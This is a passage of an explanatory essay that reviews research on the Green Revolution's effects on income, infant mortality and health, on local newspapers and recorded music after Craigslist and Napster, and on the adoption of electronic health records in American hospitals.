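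Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, used models of soil and climate to predict how much each area could gain from modern varieties. Countries with more to gain ended up with more of their workers and land in farming and fewer people in towns. The paper found no evidence that their income rose on average. Income rose in the quarter of countries that traded least and fell in more open ones.

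Trade could explain the difference. When a country has to feed itself, higher yields mean it needs fewer farmers, so people can move to factories. If it can export grain, higher yields may instead make farming more profitable and draw more people into it. That could leave the country poorer in the long run if factories are where workers and firms learn the most.

Moscona also objected that an earlier draft by Gollin and colleagues relied on how much new seed countries had planted, which may reflect how well those countries were already doing. The 2021 version answers much of this objection by using the new seeds' release dates, which no single country controlled. But it cannot rule out that something else favoured rice-growing countries after 1965. For instance, the sample includes South Korea, whose growth Moscona attributes mainly to exports. The rise in yields is well established, but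 the 17% is only a plausible estimate.

### Infant deaths

Survival measures what people want from a food supply more directly than income does. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys in which mothers in 37 countries listed their children's births and deaths. The data cover about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in 21,604 rural locations.

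Few countries recorded which villages planted the new seed, so von der Goltz and colleagues predicted each village's share of cropland under new varieties from the crops grown around it and each crop's national adoption rate. Suppose rice covers 70% of the cropland around a village and millet the other 30%. If half the country's rice land has new varieties and none of its millet land does, the prediction for that village is 0.7 × 50% = 35%. They then tested whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend where the predicted share rose faster.

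An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of land under new varieties was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in infant mortality. At the 2000 level of adoption, the estimates imply that the new varieties and the methods that came with them cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. This would account for between a quarter and a half of the decline in the sample, from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s. Von der Goltz and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year by 2000.

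The main weakness is that the researchers never observed local seed use and predicted it instead. In India, where district records exist, the predictions matched actual planting well, but elsewhere there was little to check them against. The sample also includes only rural mothers who had never moved. Better roads or clinics might explain the result if they reached the same villages at the same time, but it held up when the team allowed for separate trends near cities and coasts, and they found no significant effect in towns. In a stricter test that compared only children of the same mother, the estimate was smaller and too imprecise to be sure of, except for boys.

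Boys gained more than girls in most results. Some evidence suggests that girls benefited mainly in countries where they went to school nearly as often as boys, which would fit discrimination within families. But boys are also biologically more vulnerable in infancy and may gain more from extra food.

### Water, chemicals and diets

Moscona calculates that farm productivity in Punjab, in north-west India, rose by 138% between 1960 and 1980. Punjab led the way because it had groundwater, as did West Bengal and Tamil Nadu, according to Wellesley College's *Nutrition Shock*. Punjab's farmers now pump out more water each year than rain and canals put back, so the water table is falling. Each well also lowers the water under neighbours' land, a loss its owner does not bear. As the water sinks, farmers need deeper wells and stronger pumps, which richer farmers can afford for longer.

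The same change took place on a smaller scale across India, where the irrigated area more than doubled and farmers turned to deep tube wells. Sekhri (2011) wrote in *Missing Water* that little was known about what groundwater depletion cost.

Indian farmers used 2 million tonnes of fertiliser in 1970–71 and more than 27 million in 2018–19 (Shah 2021, *Water and Agricultural Transformation*). Short wheat wastes less nitrogen than tall wheat at the same dose, but a thirteenfold increase in fertiliser use far outweighs that saving. Some of the fertiliser and pesticide washes into drinking water. The economists Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon have linked these chemicals to infant deaths in India.

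Norman Borlaug, who led the Mexican wheat programme and won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize, argued that higher yields would spare forests because farmers could grow the same food on fewer fields. Gollin and colleagues found that countries with larger gains did use less land for food crops than they otherwise would have.

Diets narrowed as rice and wheat became cheaper and more plentiful. Before the 1960s, many Indians lived largely on millet, barley and sorghum. White rice and wheat then replaced much of these grains, and the share of Indians with diabetes rose fourfold between 1971 and 2014. Many other things changed over those years, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the change in diet increased diabetes.

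In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) tried to isolate the effect of the new crops on diabetes. They compared Indian districts with plentiful groundwater, which adopted the high-yield seed quickly, with districts that had less. In both kinds of district, they compared men born just before 1966, when the government first distributed the seed, with men born just after. Of the four groups, men born after 1966 in the groundwater-rich districts had the highest rate of diabetes in later life.

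If a district had only become richer or diagnosed more disease, diabetes should have risen just as much among men born a few years earlier, who lived through the same changes as adults. The difference between the two groups suggests that conditions in the womb and infancy mattered. Sekhri and Shastry found no effect on cancer, asthma or tuberculosis, which have less to do with diet. The diabetes result came mainly from areas where rice had become much more common, and they call the evidence for diet suggestive. They found no effect in women, possibly because the women in the data were still too young to have developed the disease.

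The grain may also have become less nutritious. In an opinion article arguing against farming that puts yield first, the economist Jayati Ghosh (2024) cites research showing that zinc in Indian rice fell by 33% and iron by 27%, with similar falls in wheat. People who eat little besides rice and wheat would be most affected.

### Dry regions and small farmers

Places without controlled water gained much less. *Technical Change and Gender Wage Inequality* (2019) finds that in India, use of the new seed rose much more in groundwater-rich districts than in others. Much of sub-Saharan Africa relied on cassava, sorghum and millet. Breeders could adapt decades of American, European and Japanese work on wheat, rice and maize, but they had much less to start from with the African staples, and new varieties of those came only in the 1980s. By 2010 new varieties covered about 30% of cropland in sub-Saharan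 Africa, half the South Asian level.

Farmers who missed out could even earn less money than before. Gollin and colleagues found signs that a crop's price fell relative to other crops after its first new variety came out. If the price of wheat drops by 20% because irrigated farms elsewhere are producing more, a farmer on dry land who sells the same amount as before earns a fifth less. Hand-loom weavers lost income in a similar way when power looms made cloth cheaper. A landless labourer in the same village as the farmer, who buys wheat, benefits from the lower price.

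Critics in the 1970s argued that the Green Revolution hurt small farmers even where it worked. They said only large landowners could afford wells and fertiliser, so these landowners would take the gains and then buy out their neighbours or evict their tenants. The seed works as well on half a hectare as on fifty, but a well costs the same whatever the size of the field it waters, so it costs a small farmer more per hectare.

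Later evidence supports part of this. Across Indian districts, Moscona found that higher farm productivity made land ownership more unequal, but also raised farm wages and improved access to schools, healthcare and good roads. In the infant mortality data, poor households gained more than others. An extra 10 percentage points of land under new varieties cut infant mortality by about 1 point among children of women who worked for wages on farms, and by 0.7 points among other children. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that the rural poor lost out, though neither study followed individual small farmers, and some may well have lost their land even as wages rose.

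### Public institutes, free seed and guaranteed prices

Publicly and charitably funded institutes did most of the breeding. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and several governments' aid agencies paid for the International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, and its sister centre for wheat and maize in Mexico. The funders had both humanitarian and Cold War motives, as the United States feared peasant revolutions in Asia and Latin America. The scale of the breeding was new. India's entire national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years.

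Because the institutes did not have to sell seed, they could work on problems shared by many poor farmers rather than those of the best-paying customers. They gave their varieties to any country that wanted them. Farmers could save grain to plant their next crop and give some to neighbours, so the new varieties often spread without the involvement of a company or government department. A private breeder would have found it hard to make money from seed that customers could copy for free. Gollin and colleagues think commercial breeders or national programmes might eventually have made the same advances, but probably at least a decade later.

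High-yield seed was not enough on its own. Shah calls the Green Revolution in India "a package deal", in which the government changed much else about farming at the same time. From 1965 the Food Corporation of India bought grain at prices announced in advance. A large harvest pushes prices down just when farmers have to repay what they borrowed for fertiliser, so having a guaranteed buyer let them take the risk of borrowing.

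The same policy helped cause some of the damage. The government bought mostly wheat and rice, so these became the safest crops to plant. This was true of rice even in Punjab, where it had been a minor crop and needs far more water than rain provides. Farmers had less reason to grow millet or pulses, which need less water and would have kept diets more varied.

### Gains against losses

Estimates of the gains already include some of the costs. Von der Goltz and colleagues compared places that adopted more new seed with places that adopted less, so any infant deaths from fertiliser or pesticide in the adopting villages lowered their estimate of the benefit. Subtracting those deaths again would count them twice. Their method misses harm from chemicals that flowed downstream to other districts, but also the benefit of lower food prices across a whole country.

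The size of the gain in infant survival is uncertain. Von der Goltz and colleagues estimate that increasing the share of cropland planted with new varieties from none to half prevents 33–38 infant deaths per 1,000 births, and they cite estimates of 15 from Indian data and 45 from a comparison of 87 countries. Around 2000, developing countries had 114 million births a year, and new varieties covered 63% of their cropland. Even the lowest estimate implies that about 2 million infant deaths were avoided each year. The diabetes that Sekhri and Shastry found is a harm, but it mostly appears in men in their late forties or older, some of whom might not have survived infancy without the extra food.

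The income estimates leave out environmental damage. Gollin and colleagues calculate that the developing world's income in 2010 was about $5 trillion higher than it would have been if the new varieties had arrived ten years later. If Moscona is right, the true figure could be far smaller, or even negative in some trading countries. The evidence that the Green Revolution was beneficial is therefore stronger for food and survival than for growth. For food and survival, the gains were much larger than the losses, and many of the gains went to the rural poor.

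Critics still oppose repeating the Green Revolution in Africa. The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* makes their case, and Punjab's water problems support it. But going without new varieties also leads to deaths. Von der Goltz and colleagues estimate that doubling the share of African cropland planted with them, from 30% to 60%, would prevent 6 to 20 infant deaths per 1,000 births, in a region where 65 per 1,000 died in 2010. The lower figure applies if African farmers, who use less fertiliser and irrigation than farmers in Asia, continue to get the smaller benefit they have had so far.

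## Newspapers and recorded music after the internet took their revenue

American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010. American sales of recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010, by the record industry's own count. In both cases, the internet offered people, for little or no money, something they used to pay for. Local news then got worse on most of the measures researchers have tried, but recorded music apparently did not.

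### How classified advertisements paid for reporting

Until the mid-1990s, the local paper was often the only way to tell a whole town about a car for sale, a flat to let or a job, so it could charge a lot for these short notices, called classified advertisements. Classifieds brought in about 30% of newspapers' revenue at the turn of the millennium, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school. The 40% sometimes quoted is a share of advertising revenue alone. Newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from selling copies in 2000, so 40% of advertising revenue was about a third of the total, roughly in line with Butts's figure.

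People who bought notices in newspapers were not trying to pay for journalism, but their money supported it. Reporting on local politics is expensive because a reporter needs years to learn the subject and win the trust of sources. Much of its value also goes to people who never buy the paper. If a mayor behaves better because a reporter is watching, everyone in town benefits. Because of this positive externality, a business that relies on selling news will produce less of it than the town would want. For part of the twentieth century, local papers had little competition for advertising and made large profits. Journalists valued political reporting more than most readers or advertisers did, and they got some of those profits spent on it.

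Craig Newmark started Craigslist, a website for classified ads, in San Francisco in 1995. Most ads were free, and the site carried no news. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2014) estimates that Craigslist saved advertisers $5 billion, in year-2000 dollars, between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers that relied heavily on classifieds cut their classified rates by 20.7%, according to *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* (Seamans).

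Much of the $5 billion was a transfer, since the money sellers saved on ads was often revenue that newspapers lost. Craigslist explains only a small part of the industry's decline. The savings come to a little over $0.6 billion a year, while newspapers' annual advertising revenue was $23 billion lower in 2010 than in 2000. Newspapers also lost display advertising to Google and Facebook, and a deep recession began in 2007. Researchers study Craigslist because it affected one source of newspapers' income and not the rest of their business, which makes its effects easier to isolate.

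### From lost advertisements to lost political editors

Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's staggered roll-out to trace those effects. Craigslist served only the San Francisco area until 2000, then reached 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. It went first to large places with good internet connections, so the researchers adjusted for population and the number of internet providers. After that adjustment, its arrival date was unrelated to the size or staffing of the local papers. Craigslist had little reason to study the news market. It also did not try hard to make money, and eBay, a part owner, took its founder, Craig Newmark, to court over that.

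Broadband spread over the same years as Craigslist and may have drawn readers away on its own, which comparing places Craigslist reached early with places it reached late may not account for. The researchers therefore also compared papers that depended on classifieds with papers that did not. They lacked each paper's accounts, so they checked whether it employed a manager for classified advertising in 2000. Papers with such a manager printed about 35% more pages of classifieds than similar papers without one. Broadband should hurt both kinds of paper, while Craigslist should mainly hurt those with a manager.

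The table uses detailed figures from an earlier draft by Djourelova and colleagues (2021) to show how much more outcomes changed after Craigslist arrived in places where papers depended on classifieds than in places where they did not.

| Measure | Extra change | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per paper | −3.0 | 21.4 |
| News executives and editors per paper | −1.0 | 10.6 |
| Editors covering politics per paper | −0.15 | 0.63 |
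| Copies sold per resident | −0.008 | 0.19 |
| Gap between Republican vote shares for president and for Congress | −1.4 points | 11 points |
| Races with an ideologically extreme candidate in the general election | +7 points | 74% |

The loss of jobs was about 14% of the average of 21 per daily paper. That average comes from staff lists in an industry yearbook, and it is low enough to suggest that the lists leave out many ordinary reporters. The cuts affected managers and editors of all kinds, but unevenly. Papers lost about a quarter of their political editors, whom the researchers identified by job titles containing words such as "politics", "government" or "city". The number of sports and entertainment editors did not clearly change. Gregory Martin, one of the researchers, told Butts that he had not expected the effects to be "so concentrated in political reporting".

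Papers printed as many pages as before with fewer people, but with less political coverage. Djourelova and colleagues searched the articles of more than 800 newspapers for politicians' names. Butts reports that mentions of candidates for local congressional seats fell 12% on average, and fell most before primary elections, when voters cannot choose by party because the candidates all belong to the same one. The 2021 draft's figure of about 30% was for the additional fall at papers that relied on classifieds. In that draft, coverage of the president and party leaders held up, and the researchers suggested that papers could fill the space with agency reports. Butts instead describes similar declines for local, state and national politicians.

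An automated sorting of two million articles by topic supports the main finding. In papers that had relied on classified ads, the share of coverage about politics fell, while the shares about sport, crime and traffic accidents did not.

The number of newspapers did not change, so judging the transition by firm survival, as much of the debate over Christensen's theory did, would understate the harm Craigslist did to local papers.

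### Readers and voters

Papers that depended on classifieds lost about 4% of their circulation per resident. Newspaper reading fell only among people likely to read the general news, which suggests that the loss didn't come from people who bought the paper for the classifieds. The researchers used surveys from 1999–2001, before Craigslist had reached most places, to work out which kinds of people tended to read the general news and which the classifieds, and then followed both groups.

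Seamans and Zhu had offered another possible reason for the loss of readers, a 3.3% rise in subscription prices at the affected papers. Djourelova and colleagues found no such rise in more complete data and concluded that readers left because the papers had less in them. These readers did not clearly turn to national newspapers, television, radio or the 100 news websites whose traffic the researchers could follow. But the data stop around 2010, and the surveys could have missed small shifts to other news sources.

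Finally, the researchers looked at ticket splitting, in which people vote for one party's candidate for president and another party's for Congress. They measured it by the gap between the Republican shares of the presidential and House votes in the same county. The gap averaged 11 points, as when the Republican candidate for president wins 55% and the one for the House wins 44%. Where papers had depended on classifieds, Craigslist's arrival cut the gap by about 1.4 points, or 13% of the average. The researchers think that voters who knew less about local candidates relied on party labels instead.

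More extreme candidates also did better. The study placed candidates on a left–right scale by who gave them money, and counted as extreme anyone outside the middle half of House candidates in 2000. This is a low bar, because if half of all candidates are extreme and two of them contest each seat, about three-quarters of races will include one by chance, close to the 74% in the table. The share rose by a further 7 points where papers had depended on classifieds.

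The evidence on votes is weaker. In the 2021 draft, extreme candidates' share of the vote rose by 5.6 points more in those areas than elsewhere. But elsewhere it fell by 3.7 points after Craigslist arrived, so the rise in those areas was only about 2 points. There is no obvious reason why Craigslist would have helped moderates anywhere, and the estimated fall could be due to chance.

Turnout in House elections did not change, and there was only weak evidence that it fell in presidential elections. The people who gave up their newspapers tended to be older, richer and better educated, groups that usually vote anyway.

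Other research on local papers has found an effect in the same direction. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018) matched American counties that had lost a newspaper with similar counties that had not, and found that ticket-splitting fell by 1.9%. The estimate for thinner papers is about seven times as large, although a closure ought to do more damage. The methods differ, but a gap that large means the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

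*Do Newspapers Matter?* (2012) examined the closure of the *Cincinnati Post* on the last day of 2007. The next year, in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most, fewer people ran for municipal office, incumbents became more likely to win re-election and turnout fell. Most of these effects faded within three years, but turnout stayed lower through 2010. The evidence comes from one city, where a rival daily temporarily increased its coverage of the same suburbs.

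None of this work tested what voters knew. Fewer split tickets are only indirect evidence of a less informed public, because party-line voting can be sensible when the parties differ greatly. Research by Jianing Li and Michael Wagner comes closer. According to *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026), a column in the Issaquah Reporter, people without a local newspaper also read less mainstream national news and more partisan news, especially if they are liberals. Those who turned to partisan sources were more likely to believe falsehoods spread by leaders of their own party. Newspapers have an interest in this conclusion. It also differs from the Craigslist research, where readers did not clearly switch to anything else, but much more partisan news has become available since 2010.

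### What a closure costs a local government

If reporters keep officials honest, public finances should be worse without them. *Financing dies in darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) tests this using the interest that American local governments pay on their bonds. Lenders have a direct reason to care whether a town manages its money well, and many of them live nearby.

In the three years after a newspaper closed, the interest rate on new local bonds was higher by 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points. For bonds that a town repays from the income of a single project, such as a toll road, the rise was 10.6 basis points. Gao and colleagues give the cost as $650,000 per bond issue, which they calculated from an average issue of $65 million lasting ten years:

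$65 million × 0.10% × 10 = $650,000.

The calculation uses ten basis points, near the top of their range. At the average rise of 5.5, the cost is about $360,000.

Economic trouble could both close a town's newspaper and make lenders wary of the town. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each county that lost a paper with a neighbour of similar population that still had one, and found that the gap in borrowing rates widened by 7.3 basis points. Closures raised rates by 10.3 basis points in counties that had few papers, and had no significant effect in counties that had many. They had no clear effect on rates for insured bonds, where an insurer pays if the town defaults, so the higher rates seem to reflect lenders' worry about default.

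They also used the spread of Craigslist to separate the effect of closures from that of local economic decline. Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points, and the closures it caused raised borrowing rates by four to six points. Djourelova and colleagues, however, found that Craigslist left the number of papers unchanged. The method also assumes that Craigslist affected borrowing costs only by closing papers. If it also weakened reporting at the papers that survived, some of the rise in rates may come from that loss of journalism rather than from closures.

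Local governments also grew after a newspaper closed. They employed about four more people per 1,000 residents and raised about $85 more tax per head. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of inefficiency. McGranahan (2018), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago giving her own views, replied to an earlier version in slides also titled *Financing Dies in Darkness?*. She said that such figures measure the size of government, which many ordinary models of politics could explain. She also asked whether the population had fallen, since that would raise any figure per head. Her objection is a good one for staffing and taxes, but it does less to explain why towns also became more likely to refinance debt on terms that nearly always lose them money.

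Campaigners have applied the estimate more widely than the evidence supports. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* applies a premium of 8.6 basis points to the estimated share of each state's borrowing in places without adequate local news. But Gao and colleagues measured how borrowing costs change when a paper closes. Some of these places may never have had a paper, and nobody has shown that they pay the same premium.

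### Recorded music after file sharing

Napster, a program that let people copy songs from one another's computers, appeared in 1999. Record companies warned that nobody would pay to make good music if listeners could take it for free. Most research on file sharing was about how much it had reduced sales. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, the economist Joel Waldfogel asked whether the music got worse.

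He built three measures of the quality of each year's new music. One counted how many of the year's albums or songs appeared on critics' retrospective lists of the best. The other two used sales and radio play, on the reasoning that better music keeps its audience for longer. Because all songs lose their audience as they age, he compared songs from different years at the same age. For example, if five-year-old songs usually get 4% of all radio play but songs from 2001 got 6% at that age, 2001 would count as a good year for new music.

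The three measures were broadly consistent with one another and with what historians of popular music say about earlier decades. Waldfogel found no sign that quality fell after Napster, and it appeared to rise on the two measures based on what people bought and heard.

His explanation is that the cost of making and selling music fell along with the revenue. A band once needed a studio, a factory to press discs, and a label to get the discs into shops and the songs onto the radio. By the mid-2000s it could record on a home computer, sell through online stores, and find listeners through internet radio and review sites. Small labels that could never have competed for shelf space produced a growing share of the best-selling albums.

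The number of new releases matters because nobody can tell in advance which songs people will love. Suppose labels release 10,000 albums a year and one in 100 is excellent, so listeners get 100 excellent albums. If cheap recording adds another 20,000 albums, each half as likely to be excellent, listeners gain 100 more, even though the average album is worse. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel applied this reasoning in a model of the American market, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that the extra releases were worth nearly 20 times as much to society as online shops' room to stock obscure records, the benefit people usually credit to them.

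Unlike the Craigslist research, Waldfogel's evidence has no comparison group, because file sharing and cheap recording arrived together and everywhere. His results show that quality held up despite the lost revenue, but they cannot rule out harm from piracy, since music might have improved even more if the revenue had survived. They also do not measure musicians' incomes. Many performers and studio workers earned less, and listeners' gains did not compensate them.

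Streaming later brought back much of the revenue that recorded music had lost. American recorded music revenue reached about $17.7 billion in 2024, still well below the 1999 peak after adjusting for inflation.

### Why music coped and local news did not

Musicians and listeners still wanted to find each other even when few people paid for music, because most of a song's value goes to the person listening to it. The internet also made it cheaper for them to connect. A report on a town's budget, by contrast, mostly benefits people other than its reader. Advertisers had been funding such reports without meaning to, and when they left, no other customer had a reason to pay for them.

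Costs also fell differently in the two industries. Digital tools made it almost free to distribute a news story, but a reporter still has to sit through the council meeting. Many people write songs for pleasure in their spare time, but very few do the routine work of local reporting, such as reading zoning applications, for the same reason. A musician from a small town can make a living from fans scattered across the world, while a story about that town's sewer contract matters only to the people who live there.

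Listeners quickly know when music is bad and can switch to something else, but readers cannot notice an investigation that nobody carried out. Martin told Butts that most people do not choose to consume political news. They used to come across it because the paper bundled it with things they wanted.

Volunteers have filled some of the gap. McGranahan pointed to very local news sites, though she called them "more labors of love" and doubted that they could support themselves. Gao and colleagues found that newspaper closures raised borrowing costs about as much in states with high internet use as in those with low use, which suggests that online sources did not replace the lost papers.

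The money saved on classifieds could in principle have paid for the reporting, since $0.6 billion would employ about 6,000 reporters at $100,000 a year each. But the savings went to millions of people selling cars and renting out apartments, who each gained a few dollars and had no reason to spend them on a town's political news.

### AI summaries, songs and books

American newspapers have kept shrinking. They had an average of 89,200 jobs of all kinds in 2024 and 83,400 in 2025, a fall of 6.5%, according to reportearth's online newsletter article *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*.

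AI now threatens the income that newspapers did not lose to Craigslist. News sites earn display advertising and subscription revenue from visitors, many of whom arrive from a search engine. Google now often places an AI-written summary above its links, and readers who get their answer there have less reason to visit the site that reported it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed a summary and in 15% of searches that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of searches that showed one.

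Google disputed Pew's method, and the comparison is flawed because summaries appear mostly for questions with a short factual answer, and people may click less after such searches anyway. A study of the summaries' roll-out, like the one on Craigslist, would give stronger evidence. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported in January 2026 that visits from Google search to a large group of news sites had fallen by about a third in a year, though changes other than summaries could have contributed. If the losses last, the Craigslist evidence suggests that publishers will cut expensive political reporting first.

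Cheap recording increased the number of new tracks, and AI is increasing it on a much larger scale. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, around a third of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer estimated that up to 70% of their plays were fraudulent, generated by automated accounts to collect royalties. Most streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, so undetected fake plays take money from real performers.

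Books are following a similar path. In a 2026 working paper on new titles sold through Amazon, Imke Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of releases rose steeply after AI writing tools spread, while the average new book attracted fewer readers. Waldfogel's reasoning about music implies that the lower average matters little if people value some of the extra books. That holds only if AI-assisted books have a real chance of being excellent and readers can find the good ones. Reviews and sales rankings helped listeners sort through three times as many albums, but they may work less well for a very large number of books that cost almost nothing to write.

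## Electronic health records in hospitals

In 2008 about 9% of American general hospitals had a basic electronic health record, a computer system in which staff can record a patient's details, order treatment and see test results. By 2018, 98% had one, according to the official figures in *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). Unlike Craigslist and Napster, which spread because people liked using them, electronic records spread largely because the government paid hospitals to install them, expecting patients to be safer. At one children's hospital, the death rate among the sickest arrivals more than doubled in the first months with electronic records, but a national study found that death rates later fell.

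### Paper charts and the HITECH Act

Paper charts usually stayed near the patient, so doctors elsewhere in the building could not read them. Doctors wrote orders for drugs, blood tests and scans by hand, and nurses or clerks passed them on. In an emergency, the doctor told the nurse what to give. Illegible handwriting or a misplaced decimal point could kill a patient. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors contributed to between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year in the United States.

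Hospitals hoped that computerised ordering would prevent many of these errors. The doctor chooses the drug, dose and timing on a screen, and the software checks the order for problems, such as too high a dose, before sending it on. Staff can read the order from anywhere in the hospital.

Congress used the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 to pay hospitals and doctors who used certified electronic record systems, then phased out the payments and penalised those who still did not. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* cites an official forecast that this would cost Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, $32.7 billion by 2019.

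The payments clearly sped up adoption. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a comparison of 4,268 hospitals that could claim the money with 851 that could not. Among eligible hospitals, the share adopting a system each year rose from 3.2% before the payments to 14.2% after. Among the others it rose from 0.1% to 3.3%. The estimated effect is therefore

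(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year.

The ineligible hospitals had adopted almost nothing beforehand, so they are an imperfect guide to what the eligible hospitals would otherwise have done. But such a large gap is hard to explain without the payments. Julia Adler-Milstein, who led the study, was less sure that the $21 billion paid to eligible hospitals was good value. She said it might not feel well spent yet, but would in another ten years.

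### Six days in Pittsburgh

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed computerised ordering in October 2002, well before the Act, and switched over the whole hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied the 1,942 children other hospitals sent there for specialised care in the 13 months before the change and the five months after it. Half were about nine months old or younger.

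Before the change, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died, or 2.80%. Afterwards, 36 of 548 died, or 6.57%, which was about 21 more deaths than expected at the old rate. After adjustment for other influences on survival, the odds of dying were an estimated 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

The new system had reduced errors as intended. An earlier study at the same hospital had found significantly fewer injuries from drugs after the installation. Managers who tracked only those injuries would have considered the project a success.

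Han and colleagues suspected that the extra deaths came from delay. Doctors had previously written orders while a sick child was still on the way. The new system did not let them enter any until the child had arrived and been registered. In *Study* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said that writing an order by hand took seconds, while entering one for a child being admitted to intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. Doctors also could not enter more orders while the pharmacist had the record open, even if the child had reacted badly to the first drug.

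A nurse then had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to review and process it before the nurse could collect the drug. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) adds that the hospital lacked working order sets (ready-made lists of the usual orders for a condition) and that the screens sometimes froze.

*Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) explains that the hospital also moved its drugs from the bedside to a central pharmacy. Nurses had been able to prepare urgent drugs from a cabinet beside the patient, but now had to wait for the order to go through the computer.

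Before the hospital installed its drug entry system, patients generally received antibiotics and other urgent drugs within government-approved time limits. Afterwards, fewer than half received critical antibiotics and infusions to support their circulation in time, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Staff had one compulsory three-hour training session. A review of the study, *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), criticised the hospital for training staff three months before the launch instead of just before they needed it.

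A safety check that delays a drug by ten minutes does little harm on an ordinary ward, but it can be fatal for a baby in shock. Carcillo thought the software, designed for general wards, could not work for patients who need many drugs quickly.

### The same software in Seattle and at Stanford

Other hospitals' experience suggests Carcillo was too pessimistic. Seattle Children's Hospital installed ordering software from the same company, Cerner, in 2003, and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford did so in 2007. Neither reported a rise in deaths. The table also includes an emergency department in Minneapolis that used software from a different company, Epic.

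| Hospital | Patients studied | Died before | Died after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Transferred children | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Stanford | All children's hospital inpatients | 1.01% | 0.72% |
| Minneapolis | Critically ill emergency patients | 10.32% | 10.31% |

*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in Seattle in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. Deaths fell, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Among the transferred children, who were most like those in the Pittsburgh study, the death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, but there were only 284 of them, and about two dozen died in the whole period. The study found no increase in deaths in the first five months after the change, the period in which they had risen in Pittsburgh.

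The Stanford study was much larger. Friedman (2010) reports that Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reviewed nearly 100,000 discharges and compared the number of deaths with the number expected from records at 42 similar hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate was 20% lower once the new system was in use, or about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been close to zero.

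Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts about the Pittsburgh and Seattle results. They concluded that the studies were "almost non-comparable" because the two hospitals had designed and installed their systems so differently.

Stanford had the advantage of starting its project a month after the Pittsburgh paper came out, and managers included the death rate among 32 measures they reported to the hospital's board. In *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010), Longhurst described 18 months of planning, during which staff ran the new system alongside paper to see whether it worked in practice. The hospital wrote 300 order sets. It also switched off most automatic warnings, because doctors who see too many start to ignore them. For the first six months, staff could not register critically ill premature babies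 fast enough, so they kept those babies' orders on paper.

Stanford switched over all at once, as Pittsburgh had. Preparation therefore seems to have mattered more than the length of the switch itself.

Longhurst suspected that faster treatment explained much of the fall in deaths. The time between ordering an urgent drug and giving it fell by 20% at Stanford, whereas in Pittsburgh urgent drugs had arrived later. Injuries from drugs were already rare at Stanford and did not change significantly, he said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). If he is right, computerised ordering saved lives at Stanford largely by shortening waits, although hospitals had bought it to prevent errors.

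The Minneapolis study tests this explanation further, because doctors there also had to wait until a patient arrived before ordering anything. In *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients*, Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues put the delay at three to five minutes. But most drugs stayed in the treatment room, and doctors could still give spoken orders for drugs needed immediately to save a life. Doctors treated about 3,000 critically ill patients in the year before the change and about as many in the year after, and the death rate stayed the same.

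The one worrying result in Minneapolis was that the share of patients who went home from hospital, instead of to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, fell from 66.8% to 64.3%, which could mean that some recovered less well. The doctors complained mainly that at least one of them now spent the first critical minutes at a computer with his "back to the patient". The hospital later let staff register patients before arrival, so doctors could place roughly 75% of orders in advance.

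### What a single hospital's figures cannot show

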